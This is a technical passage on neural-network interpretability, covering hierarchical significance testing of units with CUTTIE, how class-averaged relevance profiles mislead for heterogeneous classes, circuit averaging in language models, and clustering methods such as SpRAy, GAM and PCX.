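*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* introduced CUTTIE in October 2026 for the network that uses DNA to predict responses in different cell types. CUTTIE tests which units carry information about the measured responses while keeping the family-wise error rate below a chosen level. It handles correlated units by testing groups before individual units.

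The procedure takes a trained network with fixed weights and scores each unit on each input, using either the unit's activation or its LRP relevance to each class. For relevance, it subtracts the unit's mean relevance across the classes on that input. It centres the measured responses in the same way, because the aim is to explain differences between classes.

The next step is to build a tree that divides the whole layer into smaller and smaller clusters until each contains one unit. The distance between units $j$ and $k$ is $1 - |\rho_{jk}|$, where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation of their scores, so units with similar or opposite scores are grouped together. The researchers must build the tree and run the tests on different data. Otherwise, chance patterns in the test data could determine which hypotheses they test.

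At each cluster, a conditional independence test asks whether the cluster's scores contain information about the responses that the other units' scores do not. To do this, it predicts the response from the units outside the cluster and predicts each score inside the cluster from the same units. Each prediction leaves a residual, the part that it could not explain. For input $i$, class $c$ and unit $j$, the test multiplies the two residuals:

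$$T_{icj} = \big(\text{response residual}\big)_{ic} \times \big(\text{score residual}\big)_{icj}.$$

If the cluster adds no information and the predictions are accurate enough, these products average to about zero. The test divides each average by its standard error and takes the largest absolute value over the cluster's units and all classes. It then computes a p-value by comparing this maximum with its distribution under chance alone, which is estimated from simulated draws with the same correlations.

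The method then adjusts the p-value for the size of the cluster. With $M$ units in the layer and $|C|$ in the cluster, the cluster passes at level $\alpha$ if

$$p_C \times \frac{M}{|C|} \le \alpha.$$

For a layer of 100 units and an overall significance level of 5 per cent, the procedure tests the whole layer at 5 per cent, a cluster of 20 at 1 per cent and a single unit at 0.05 per cent. It tests a cluster only if the larger cluster containing it has passed. The search might therefore narrow from 100 units to 20 and then to two near-duplicates, and stop there because neither adds enough beyond the other to pass alone.

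This adjustment controls the error even though the tree contains many overlapping clusters. A cluster is null if it adds no information. If a null cluster passes by mistake, every cluster above it has passed too, so the highest null cluster on that branch has also passed by mistake. It is therefore enough to limit errors among these highest null clusters. None of them contains another, so they don't overlap, and their sizes add up to at most $M$. Each passes by mistake with a probability of at most $\alpha|C|/M$, and these probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$.

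A second tree groups the classes. For each group, the method centres the scores and responses within the group and repeats the search. Half of the permitted error goes to the comparison of all classes, and the smaller groups divide the other half. A study of several layers also has to divide the error among the layers.

### Finding informative units in simulated DNA

The simulated network read random DNA sequences with up to 32 short patterns inserted. It had one unit for each pattern, and 16 of the patterns affected the responses of four classes. Half of the 16 used units detected irrelevant patterns. In 200 repetitions of each setting, CUTTIE's family-wise error rate stayed close to the intended 5 per cent. Ranking the units by average absolute relevance and keeping the top eight almost always selected at least one uninformative unit.

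With 2,000 or more sequences, CUTTIE found nearly all the informative units. In one run with 2,000 sequences, it selected exactly the eight units that were both informative and used. When some irrelevant patterns tended to occur with relevant ones, testing each unit alone also produced false positives almost every time, given enough data.

The tree helped when pairs of units had a correlation of 0.9. CUTTIE traced the information to almost every such pair with only 200 sequences, while conditional tests of single units needed at least 2,000. To identify the separate units in a pair, CUTTIE needed as much data as the single-unit tests.

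In this comparison, a false positive is a unit that detects a pattern with no effect on the measured responses. The network still used these units to produce its outputs, so they belong in a relevance profile. The ranking's error rate of nearly 100 per cent therefore doesn't mean that averaged relevance fails to find the units a network uses. CUTTIE's test is stricter than a test for nonzero relevance because it also checks whether the relevance is informative about the world outside the network.

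### What centring hides in the zebrafish network

The real network predicts how accessible a stretch of zebrafish DNA is in 12 embryonic cell types. Cells can read a gene only where the DNA is accessible. The researchers analysed 18,000 stretches, the 1,500 most specific to each cell type. They tested each of the five layers at a significance level of 0.5 per cent, which limits the family-wise error rate to 2.5 per cent. For one of the smaller groups of cell types, any one of the 128 units in the first layer would need a p-value of about 0.000002 to be significant.

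There is therefore strong statistical evidence that the 112 units CUTTIE selected carry information about differences between cell types. The first-layer units detected patterns that matched the binding sites of proteins known to act in the corresponding cells, such as GATA2 for the endoderm, the inner layer of the embryo. The error guarantee doesn't cover these matches.

It doesn't extend to sharing either. Centring gives a score of zero to any unit that is equally relevant to every class, as it did to unit B in the example with pandas, polar bears and koalas. If a unit scores zero on every input, CUTTIE removes it before building the tree. About 94 per cent of the signal in this dataset is common to all the cell types, so units that detect whether DNA is accessible in general could be among the most important in the network, but CUTTIE would leave them out.

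Within smaller groups too, a unit that is equally relevant to two neural cell types scores zero if the group contains only those two. Passing the test would mean that the unit helps to tell them apart. If they share the unit, the expected result is a failure to pass, but *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* warns that such a failure may just reflect too little data. The paper's observation that related cell types share units in the middle layers is plausible but descriptive.

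CUTTIE also works without centring, on one class at a time. A researcher could run it separately for each cell type, dividing the permitted error among the 12 runs, and call a unit shared if it passes for at least two types with relevance of the same sign. This would also detect units that the network uses for every cell type, which centring hides. The tests could still miss units with close duplicates, because each one measures what a unit adds to the rest of its layer.

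## How averaging misleads when a class is heterogeneous

Suppose some panda photographs are close-ups, some are wide shots, and a few show the animal through a zoo fence. If the network relies on different units for each kind, the class is heterogeneous. A subtype is a group of images for which the network relies on similar units.

### The class mean as a weighted sum

Let subtype $k$ make up a share $\pi_k$ of class $c$, and let $r_{ckj}$ be the mean score of unit $j$ on that subtype. The unit's entry in the class profile is then

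$$r_{cj} = \sum_k \pi_k\, r_{ckj}.$$

For gradients, this is the axiom of distribution linearity, but the formula holds for the mean of any local score.

The variance of the scores has two parts. If $\sigma_{ckj}^2$ is the variance among images of the same subtype, the variance over the whole class is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, \sigma_{ckj}^2 \;+\; \sum_k \pi_k\, (r_{ckj} - r_{cj})^2 .$$

The first sum measures variation within subtypes and the second measures differences between them. Adding more images reduces the standard error of the mean but does not change either sum.

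### Three units with the same mean

For example, three units might have the following scores for the panda logit on panda images. Unit E scores +1 on close-ups, which make up 70 per cent of the class, and −1 on the rest. Unit F scores 0.4 on every image. Unit G, which responds to fences, scores 4 on the 10 per cent of images with a fence and 0 on the rest.

| Unit | Mean | Variance | Mean absolute score | Share of positive scores |
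|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.4 | 0.84 | 1 | 70% |
| F | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| G | 0.4 | 1.44 | 0.4 | 10% |

The three units are identical in the class profile. All the variance of E and G lies between subtypes. The variance is $0.7 \times 0.6^2 + 0.3 \times 1.4^2 = 0.84$ for E and $0.1 \times 3.6^2 + 0.9 \times 0.4^2 = 1.44$ for G.

Averaging absolute values distinguishes E, whose score rises to 1, but it doesn't separate G from F. Neither does the ratio of the signed to the absolute average, which is 0.4 for E and 1 for both F and G. The share of positive scores separates all three units here, but a small change in the scores can alter it greatly. If G scored 0.01 instead of 0 on the images without a fence, its share would be 100 per cent.

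A large variance doesn't prove that a class has subtypes either. If a unit's scores were normally distributed around 0.4 with a variance of 0.84, about 67 per cent of them would be positive, so the unit would look much like E in the table even though all its variance was noise within a single group. Telling the two cases apart requires the individual scores.

Now suppose that half of the panda images in a new test set are close-ups. E's mean falls to zero, even though the network hasn't changed and E's score on each kind of image is the same as before. If the share of fenced images rises from 10 to 20 per cent, G's mean doubles to 0.8, and G, which was tied with F, now ranks well above it.

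### What can go wrong in the average

Four separate errors are at work in these examples. The first is cancellation, which lowers E's mean.

Second, the common subtype can dominate the class profile. Suppose a class has two subtypes that rely on entirely different units and have equally strong profiles. If the subtypes make up 90 and 10 per cent of the class, the class profile has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the common subtype's profile and 0.11 with the rare one's. A reader of the class profile learns almost nothing about how the network recognises the rare subtype. A rarely used unit can stand out in the class profile only if its scores are large enough to make up for its rarity, as G's are.

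The third error is a profile that describes no member of the class. If the same two subtypes each make up half of the class, the class profile has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. It includes the important units of both subtypes at half strength, a combination that the network does not use on any image.

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, built a dataset with this structure. Each example had two features, A and B, but only A predicted the class in half of the data and only B in the other half. They trained a small network to 99 per cent accuracy and scored each feature's importance for 2,000 test examples. The typical explanation for 953 of them gave A a weight of 0.93 and B a weight of 0.07. For the other 1,047, the weights were 0.05 and 0.95. Averaging these typical explanations, weighted by group size, gives about 0.47 for A and 0.53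 for B, which suggests that the network uses both features on every example, although it almost always relies mainly on one.

In their second experiment, A was the predictive feature in 75 per cent of cases. The typical explanations were similar to those in the first, but the combined weights are about 0.71 and 0.29. This is the fourth error, dependence on how the data were collected. A reader could easily take the shift from 0.47 to 0.71 for a change in how the network treats A, when most of it comes from the mix of examples. (These are scores for input features, and Ibrahim and colleagues use absolute values, so the experiment can't show cancellation.)

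### False verdicts about sharing

Each of these errors can change the verdict on whether two classes share a unit. Suppose that polar bears also appear behind zoo fences, and that G does the same thing for them as for pandas, adding 4 to the correct logit on every fenced image. Suppose too that E supports the correct class in close-ups and counts against it in other images, whichever bear is in the picture. With a threshold of 0.3, the verdict depends on how photographers happened to take the pictures:

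| Unit | Subtype and its share of each class | Panda mean | Polar bear mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Fence: 10% of pandas, 10% of polar bears | 0.4 | 0.4 | Shared |
| G | Fence: 10% of pandas, 2% of polar bears | 0.4 | 0.08 | Specific to pandas |
| G | Fence: 5% of pandas, 5% of polar bears | 0.2 | 0.2 | Matters to neither |
| E | Close-up: 70% of pandas, 30% of polar bears | 0.4 | −0.4 | Opposing |
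| E | Close-up: 50% of pandas, 70% of polar bears | 0 | 0.4 | Specific to polar bears |

The network processes each kind of image, fenced or close-up, in the same way throughout, and only the proportions of the two kinds differ.

Even the first verdict is easy to misread. Both classes use G, but each for only a tenth of its images. If we pick one panda image and one polar bear image at random, G matters to both in 1 per cent of cases. A unit like F with a mean of 0.4 for both classes would matter to both every time.

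Absolute averages would give E a score of 1 for both classes in the last two rows, showing that it affects them equally. They wouldn't change the conclusions about G.

Strict significance tests add to the problem. With 50 images per class, G's mean has a standard error of about 0.17, so it lies only 2.4 standard errors from zero, far short of the 5.7 needed after a Bonferroni correction for 4,096 units and 1,000 classes. F would pass easily. Such tests therefore tend to remove units that serve rare subtypes, and a unit that passes for one class but fails for another will look class-specific.

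### Horses recognised by a source tag

Photographs of horses provide a well-known example of several strategies within one class. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that turns local image patterns into statistics and feeds them to a linear classifier. They detected horses about equally well, with average precisions of 82 and 80 per cent.

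Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the neural network relied on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier often relied on a source tag, a line of copyright text near the bottom of about a fifth of the horse images. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these images, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier detected one. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

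Researchers call this kind of behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the heatmaps and found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies to recognize horses. It relied on a horse and rider in some pictures, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in others. The other two strategies both relied on the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

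They also averaged the heatmaps over all horse images. In the average, relevance is concentrated at the bottom and in the bottom left corner, which they take as a sign that the bias affects the class as a whole. But the average alone can't show this, because weak reliance on the corner in every picture would produce the same map as strong reliance in a fifth of them, just as F and G have the same mean. The share of tagged images and the separate clusters favour the second explanation. The average also depends on which images are in the collection. In horse photographs without tags, the corner would have much less relevance, and the classifier would seem more reliable than it is.

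The horse example isn't direct evidence about units, because the classifier isn't a neural network and the scores belong to pixels. The same study found a closer case in its neural network, which accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use as evidence for the class. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Inspecting heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes hadn't revealed the problem, but clustering did. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't score hidden units, but a network that relies on padding for some aeroplanes and on the aircraft for others probably uses different units in the two cases.

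### Averages over prompts in language models

Research on language models provides more direct evidence. Here, the prompts for a task correspond to the images in a class. Researchers score the connections between a model's components on each prompt, average the scores, and keep the highest-ranked connections as the "circuit" for the task.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created heterogeneous sets by mixing two tasks in equal parts. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads what is in each box and must then name the contents of one. They kept the top 5 per cent of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced the activations on the rest with those from a different prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the model's full preference for the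 right answer, and 0 means it preserves none.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each separate task is useless for the other task's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture works for both because averaging has combined two mechanisms in one list. Of the connections in the mixture's circuit, 28 per cent also appear in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the one for addition, 55 per cent only in the one for entity binding, and 2 per cent in neither. A retention test can't reveal that the list combines two mechanisms, because the list contains the connections required for each kind of prompt. The 20 channels that were nearly enough to recognise ski resorts could also be a combined list.

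Errors in the gradient estimates don't explain the result. Rai and colleagues also measured each connection's effect directly for one pair of tasks in GPT-2, and the mixed circuit still worked for both. However, mixing does not always preserve both mechanisms. When they used a cruder gradient method on addition and entity binding, the mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Addition dominated even though each task supplied half of the prompts, because a task's influence on the average depends on the size of its scores as well as its share of the prompts.

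They also varied the proportions. One GPT-2 task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When this task supplied 30 per cent of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88 per cent as faithful on it as a circuit built for that task alone, and at 40 per cent it was just as faithful. So averaging preserves the mechanism of a fairly large minority when the list is long enough. Rai and colleagues warn that it may only partly recover rarer mechanisms.

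Mixing two tasks on purpose guarantees heterogeneity, so looking inside a single task is more informative. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing the word order or the number of boxes, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked for another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one direction, and 7 in neither. Those 7 are the best evidence of different mechanisms, because a one-way result could also mean that one mechanism contains the other. None of the 7 came from addition or sequence completion, so different wording doesn't always mean a different mechanism.

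Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper division among circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, which were built from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but almost not at all between groups. Averaging over all the templates would therefore produce a circuit that matches neither group.

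A poor fit to individual prompts does not by itself show that a class is heterogeneous. Wu and colleagues found that the faithfulness of an averaged circuit varied widely from prompt to prompt, but it varied nearly as much when they built a separate circuit for each prompt. The most extreme values came from prompts on which the model barely preferred one answer to the other, because faithfulness is divided by that preference and a small divisor magnifies small errors. Comparing the prompts' attribution scores or circuits directly avoids this problem.

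### Cancellation across positions and prompts

In a language model, scores can also cancel within a single prompt. A connection has a separate score at the position of each token (a word or part of a word), and positive and negative scores can cancel when they are added up. Adding them is like pooling a channel over the positions of an image.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this cancellation matters in GPT-2 small. They ranked connections once by summing absolute scores over all positions and prompts. For a second ranking, they summed signed scores over the positions in each prompt, then summed the absolute values of those totals over the prompts. Of the top 1 per cent of connections, 17.1 per cent differed between the two rankings. Repeating the same method on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9 per cent,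 so cancellation accounts for most of the difference.

Summing absolute values caused a different problem. A connection with small scores at many positions could outrank one with a large score at a single position, which is the same confusion as between F and G, but across positions instead of images. When Haklay and colleagues compared the sum over positions with the largest score at any position, 17.5 per cent of the top connections changed.

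The effect probably varies between tasks. For prompts that repeat an earlier passage, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that 64 to 74 per cent of the attribution in five models falls on the position where the model makes its prediction. That leaves less attribution at other positions to offset it.

The first two rankings in Haklay and colleagues' test take absolute values before combining prompts, so they can't detect cancellation across prompts. Wu and colleagues give an example of how an effect could reverse between prompts. They took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and applied the same intervention to another prompt, where it encouraged singular verbs.

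*Circuit-Diff* (2026) deals with reversals by excluding them. It tests several phrasings of the same fact and discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings. It then combines the remaining scores with a power mean,

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m} s_p^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $s_p$ is the size of the score on phrasing $p$. Setting $\rho = \tfrac12$ rewards features that recur across phrasings, and $\rho = 2$ rewards features with a large effect on any of them. For the panda units, $\rho = \tfrac12$ gives 0.4 for F and 0.04 for G, while $\rho = 2$ gives 0.4 for F and 1.26 for G, so the two settings together distinguish units that the ordinary mean confuses. E would disappear from the results. This is reasonable when looking for features that always work in the same direction, but E affects every image in the class.

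Kramár and colleagues describe another kind of cancellation, which occurs within a single input, before any averaging. A component's direct effect on the output can offset its indirect effect through later layers, so its gradient is close to zero. Taking the absolute value of each example's score doesn't help, because the score is already close to zero.

### When the average is the right answer

The class average is still correct if the question is about the mean response of a population. Suppose the scores of E, F and G are gradients. Raising any one of these units by a small amount $\varepsilon$ on every panda image then raises the mean panda logit by $0.4\varepsilon$, so a method that measures this effect should give all three the same score. It is a mistake, however, to read 0.4 as a description of what a unit does on each image.

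Leino and colleagues' distributional influence lets the researcher choose which population to average over. Their removal test suggests that some classes are homogeneous enough for the average to also describe most members.

The average depends on the data, so the researcher has to choose the right population. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point about language models, where the results of an intervention apply only to the distribution of prompts used. If the subtypes are known, the mixture formula can also correct for an unrepresentative sample. For example, if close-ups make up 70 per cent of the sample but the researcher knows that they make up half of all panda photographs, weighting E's subtype means of +1 and −1 equally gives zero, the correct average for that population.

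Researchers also care about properties of a population other than the mean logit, such as accuracy. Suppose that the panda logit leads the next highest by 3 on every image, and that each unit's score is exactly how much removing it would reduce this lead. Removing any one of the three units lowers the mean lead to 2.6. Without F, the lead is 2.6 on every image. Without E, it is 2 on close-ups and 4 on the rest, so the network still recognises every panda in both cases. Without G, the lead stays at 3 on most images but falls to −1 on the fenced ones, so the network misclassifies 10 per cent of the class. The average correctly predicts the change in the mean lead for all three units, but it doesn't show that only removing G affects accuracy.

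## Describing the variation within a class

Units E, F and G all have a mean relevance of 0.4 for pandas, but their scores vary across the photographs in very different ways. Computing a class profile already produces these scores. The simplest summaries describe one unit at a time and assume nothing about subtypes. More elaborate methods group images on which the network relies on similar units, but they require more images and assumptions.

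### Spread and quantiles

| Unit | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.4 | 0.92 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| G | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The quartiles show that E supports the class in some panda images and counts against it in others, but they make G look irrelevant because fewer than a quarter of the images contain a fence. The 95th percentile reveals G's effect, though not reliably in small samples. With 50 images, that percentile is the third-highest score, and it would be zero in about one sample in nine because fewer than three of the images would contain a fence.

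A more informative summary splits the mean into how often a unit matters and how much. The researcher chooses a threshold, such as 0.3, and reports the share of images whose absolute score exceeds it, along with the mean score on those images. For G on pandas, these are 10 per cent and 4, and their product is 0.4. If only 2 per cent of polar bear photographs contain a fence, the figures become 2 per cent and 4. G would count as specific to pandas under a threshold on the mean, but the split summary shows that it has the same effect on fenced bears of both species.

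These numbers still describe each unit separately. Suppose that units H and I each score 2 on half of the panda images and 0 on the other half. If both units score 2 on the same images, the network uses them together. If they score 2 on opposite halves, the class has two subtypes that rely on different units. Each unit's summary numbers are the same in both cases, and only the correlation between H and I differs.

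### The share of positive scores in TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used a share of positive scores in their method TCAV, which stands for testing with concept activation vectors. TCAV measures how a class depends on a concept that may involve many units, such as how zebras depend on stripes. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The vector $v$, of length one and perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, represents stripes. If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on image $x$ and $h$ for the zebra logit as a function of them, the sensitivity of the logit to stripes is

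$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive. If $v$ points along the axis of a single unit, $S(x)$ is that unit's gradient, so the score is the share of images on which a small increase in the unit's activation would raise the logit.

Discarding magnitude has some advantages. The share always lies between 0 and 1, and a few images with very large gradients can't dominate it. Unlike the average gradient, it doesn't depend on a unit's scale, because rescaling a unit never changes the sign of its gradient. It is also the same for the probability and the log-probability, because their gradients differ only by a positive factor.

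Because the score counts only the share of images on which the gradient is positive, a concept that raises the logit by a negligible amount on every image gets a perfect score. The score can also mislead about the direction of the average effect. If a unit's gradient is 0.1 on 60 per cent of the images and −1 on the rest, the score is 0.6, but the mean gradient is −0.34. In a last hidden layer with a linear readout, the gradient of a logit is the same on every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could take magnitude into account.

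Even a random set of pictures produces some vector $v$. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and test whether the mean score differs from 0.5. This guards against meaningless directions but can also reject a meaningful one. A concept that reliably raises the logit on half of the class and lowers it on the other half scores 0.5 every time and fails the test, although it affects every image. Single units don't need this test, because their directions are not learned. The relevant error for them is sampling error over images. With 50 images, a share of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

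### Averages within known subgroups

If the photographs carry labels such as "close-up" and "wide shot", a researcher can average each subgroup separately. This assumes that the labels match distinctions that affect the network. A simple way to check is to calculate the proportion of a unit's variance that lies between subgroups. For E it is 100 per cent if the labels mark close-ups, and probably close to zero if they mark the day of the week. Some variance will lie between any groups by chance. With $K$ arbitrary groups of $n$ images in total, the expected proportion is $(K-1)/(n-1)$, or about 8 per cent for five groups and 50 images.

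Input features raise another difficulty, which medical recordings illustrate. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, studied networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms. The dataset contains 21,799 recordings, each with 12 leads (different electrical views of the heart). They scored every time point by the size of its gradient and averaged the scores over patients with the same diagnosis.

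Heartbeats fall at different times in different recordings, so an unaligned average would spread a spike's relevance evenly over the whole beat. If a beat lasts 800 milliseconds and its relevant spike lasts 40, the spike covers any given time point in only one recording in 20. Wagner and colleagues located the tallest spike of each beat, the R-peak, and extracted the stretch from 300 milliseconds before it to 500 after. As an alternative, they trained a second network to divide recordings into 24 kinds of segment, then averaged the scores for each kind. The aligned averages made medical sense. For earlier heart attacks at the front of the heart, the relevance in two different networks was concentrated at the start of the main spike in leads V1 and V2, where cardiologists also look.

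Units need much less alignment, because each unit computes the same function of every input and pooling removes the effect of position. Units can be matched by index only within one network, since the hundredth unit of a separately trained network may do something unrelated.

Alignment and pooling both discard information. Averaging over beats can't show whether a network relies on irregular intervals between them, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge. They also averaged only the 100 recordings with the highest predictions for each diagnosis. These show the network's usual pattern most clearly but probably leave out subtypes that it recognises with less confidence.

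### Spectral clustering of relevance maps

When no labels are available, a clustering algorithm can group the images by their scores. Lapuschkin and colleagues used Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to find the strategies behind the horse and aeroplane predictions. It has four steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Build a graph that links similar maps. If $W$ holds the strengths of the links and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each map's total, the standard graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$.
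3. Compute the eigenvalues of the Laplacian. If the maps fall into $k$ groups with no links between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. With a few weak links, there are $k$ small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called an eigengap.
4. Use the eigenvectors to assign maps to clusters, plot the maps so that similar ones lie close together, and inspect the clusters by eye.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found large eigengaps for aeroplanes, which indicated that the network had several distinct strategies for that class and led them to discover the padding. They stress that their method can separate strategies even when the predictions look the same, which comparing accuracy can't do.

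The same steps work for hidden units if a vector of unit scores replaces each map, though the clusters may differ. SpRAy clustered source tags in upright pictures separately from those in wide ones, probably because the tags covered different pixels. Clustering by channel scores pooled over positions would be more likely to group them together.

### Rank distances and medoids

Ibrahim and colleagues developed Global Attribution Mapping, or GAM, for features with a clear meaning, such as the odour of a mushroom. It takes the absolute value of each example's scores and divides them by their total. Each example then has a ranking of features, with weights that add up to one. For two examples with normalised scores $p_i$ and $q_i$, one of GAM's distances is

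$$d = \sum_{i<j} w_i\, w_j\, I_{ij}, \qquad w_i = p_i\, q_i,$$

where $I_{ij}$ is 1 if the two examples rank features $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders and 0 otherwise. With 4,096 units, each comparison involves about 8.4 million pairs. For large problems, Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend a faster distance, which multiplies $w_i$ by the squared difference in rank and adds up the results.

GAM then picks $K$ examples as medoids and assigns every other example to the nearest one. In each cluster, the member with the smallest total distance to the others becomes the new medoid. GAM repeats the assignment and the update until nothing changes. Each medoid is a real example, so every profile GAM produces describes at least one member of the class.

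Two of these choices work poorly for relevance profiles. Taking absolute values removes the difference between E's scores of 1 and −1, so subtypes that differ only in sign merge. The weights can also make the distance too small when two examples rely on different features. The distance between scores of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) is 0.058, but between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95), which differ far more, it is only 0.003, because each product $w_i$ contains a small number. Two examples with no important feature in common would have a distance of zero. Cosine distance handles that case correctly and keeps the signs.

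GAM recovered the groups in synthetic data where either feature A or feature B determined the class. With only two features, examples whose attributions rank the features in the same order have a distance of exactly zero, so any positive distance is enough to separate the rest. When A was the predictive feature in 75 per cent of cases, the clusters contained 72 and 28 per cent of the examples.

The cluster sizes depended heavily on the attribution method. On the balanced data, GAM found two groups of nearly equal size with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each example. With integrated gradients, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members, and their sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline. The network and the data were the same for both methods, so a cluster's size isn't a reliable measure of a subtype's true share.

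Ibrahim and colleagues also tested GAM by asking 55 crowd workers to remove the three least important features from an explanation of a credit model. In 94 per cent of cases, the workers removed the three that were pure noise. This is stronger evidence that the explanations are readable than that the clusters are accurate.

### A Gaussian mixture for each class

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced prototypical concept-based explanations, or PCX, which apply directly to hidden units. For every training image of a class, the method computes the relevance of each channel to the class and collects the results in a vector $\nu$. It then describes the distribution of these vectors as a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped distributions in many dimensions:

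$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\ \mu_i, \Sigma_i).$$

Each Gaussian represents one subtype. Its weight $\lambda_i$ is the subtype's share of the class, its mean $\mu_i$ is the subtype's relevance profile, and its covariance $\Sigma_i$ describes which channels vary together. Dreyer and colleagues call the mean a prototype and illustrate it with the nearest real image. With a single Gaussian, the prototype is the ordinary class relevance profile.

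The mixture also shows how a new image differs from its subtype. The difference $\nu - \mu_i$ has positive entries for channels with more relevance than usual and negative entries for channels with less. In one photograph of a flamingo, water had more relevance and red had less than in the nearest prototype. A low $p(\nu)$ indicates that none of the profiles describes the image well.

Several prototypes found in ImageNet networks look like real subtypes, including different kinds of hen and different habitats of polar bears. Others exposed problems in the training data, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat", and white wolves and lynxes behind fences. In the class "carton", the researchers found a group of images of cats sitting in cartons, for which the network used cat features as evidence for a carton. This group got its own prototype only when they increased the number of Gaussians.

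To test the method quantitatively, Dreyer and colleagues took eight animal classes from the same family, such as eight kinds of snake, and treated each as a subtype. Coverage is the percentage of new images that the method assigned to the correct class (guessing would give 12.5%). Stability is the average cosine similarity, as a percentage, between matching prototypes computed on different subsets of the data.

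| Network | Coverage, relevance | Coverage, mean activation | Stability, relevance | Stability, mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 56.4 | 24.8 | 91.7 | 98.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.5 | 41.6 | 90.6 | 98.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 71.3 | 36.1 | 96.1 | 92.8 |

Relevance separates the groups much better than activation. Part of the gap may arise because relevance vectors for different classes explain different outputs. The test also can't confirm subtypes within a class, because it uses whole classes in place of subtypes, and the network learned to tell classes apart.

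Activation prototypes are more stable in two of the three networks but far less informative. The stability figures need careful interpretation because profiles that share a large component have a high cosine similarity whether or not the differences between them are reproducible. Subtracting the class mean before comparing prototypes would be a stricter test.

K-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of $K$ averages, reached a coverage of 55.7, 62.8 and 66.9 in the three networks, so the mixture's advantage was modest. Estimating the covariances also requires many images. For 512 channels, each $\Sigma_i$ has 131,328 separate entries, and if a subtype has fewer than 512 images, the estimate has no inverse, so the density can't be computed without a correction. Dreyer and colleagues warn that their method becomes unstable with few images.

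### Splitting a unit instead of a class

PURE, Dreyer and colleagues' method for polysemantic units, takes the images that activate a unit most and scores how much each lower-layer unit contributed to the activation. It groups the images by these scores with k-means, and the centre of each group defines a "virtual" unit. For a new image, PURE computes the scores again and assigns the activation to the virtual unit with the nearest centre.

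PURE could refine a relevance matrix. If a unit responds to bamboo in panda photographs and to ice in polar bear photographs, PURE could replace the unit's column with two, one for each virtual unit. For each image, one virtual unit gets the original unit's score and the other gets zero, so the two new columns add up to the old one. The panda and polar bear classes would then no longer appear to share the unit. The assignment is less certain for weak activations, because PURE learns its groups from the strongest ones.

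Dreyer and colleagues judged the groups with CLIP, a network whose representations of similar images lie close together. In ResNet-50, splitting made the images in a group clearly more alike for only a few hundred of the 2,048 units, so most units seem to have a single meaning, at least at their highest activations.

Some failures show why splitting needs human judgement. One unit seemed to have three meanings, so two groups could not separate them. Another responded to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the windmills and dogs in separate groups, although the unit apparently detected the same thing in both. For a unit active on lacewings, an insect class in ImageNet, PURE grouped the images by class because the lacewing photographs had almost identical scores.

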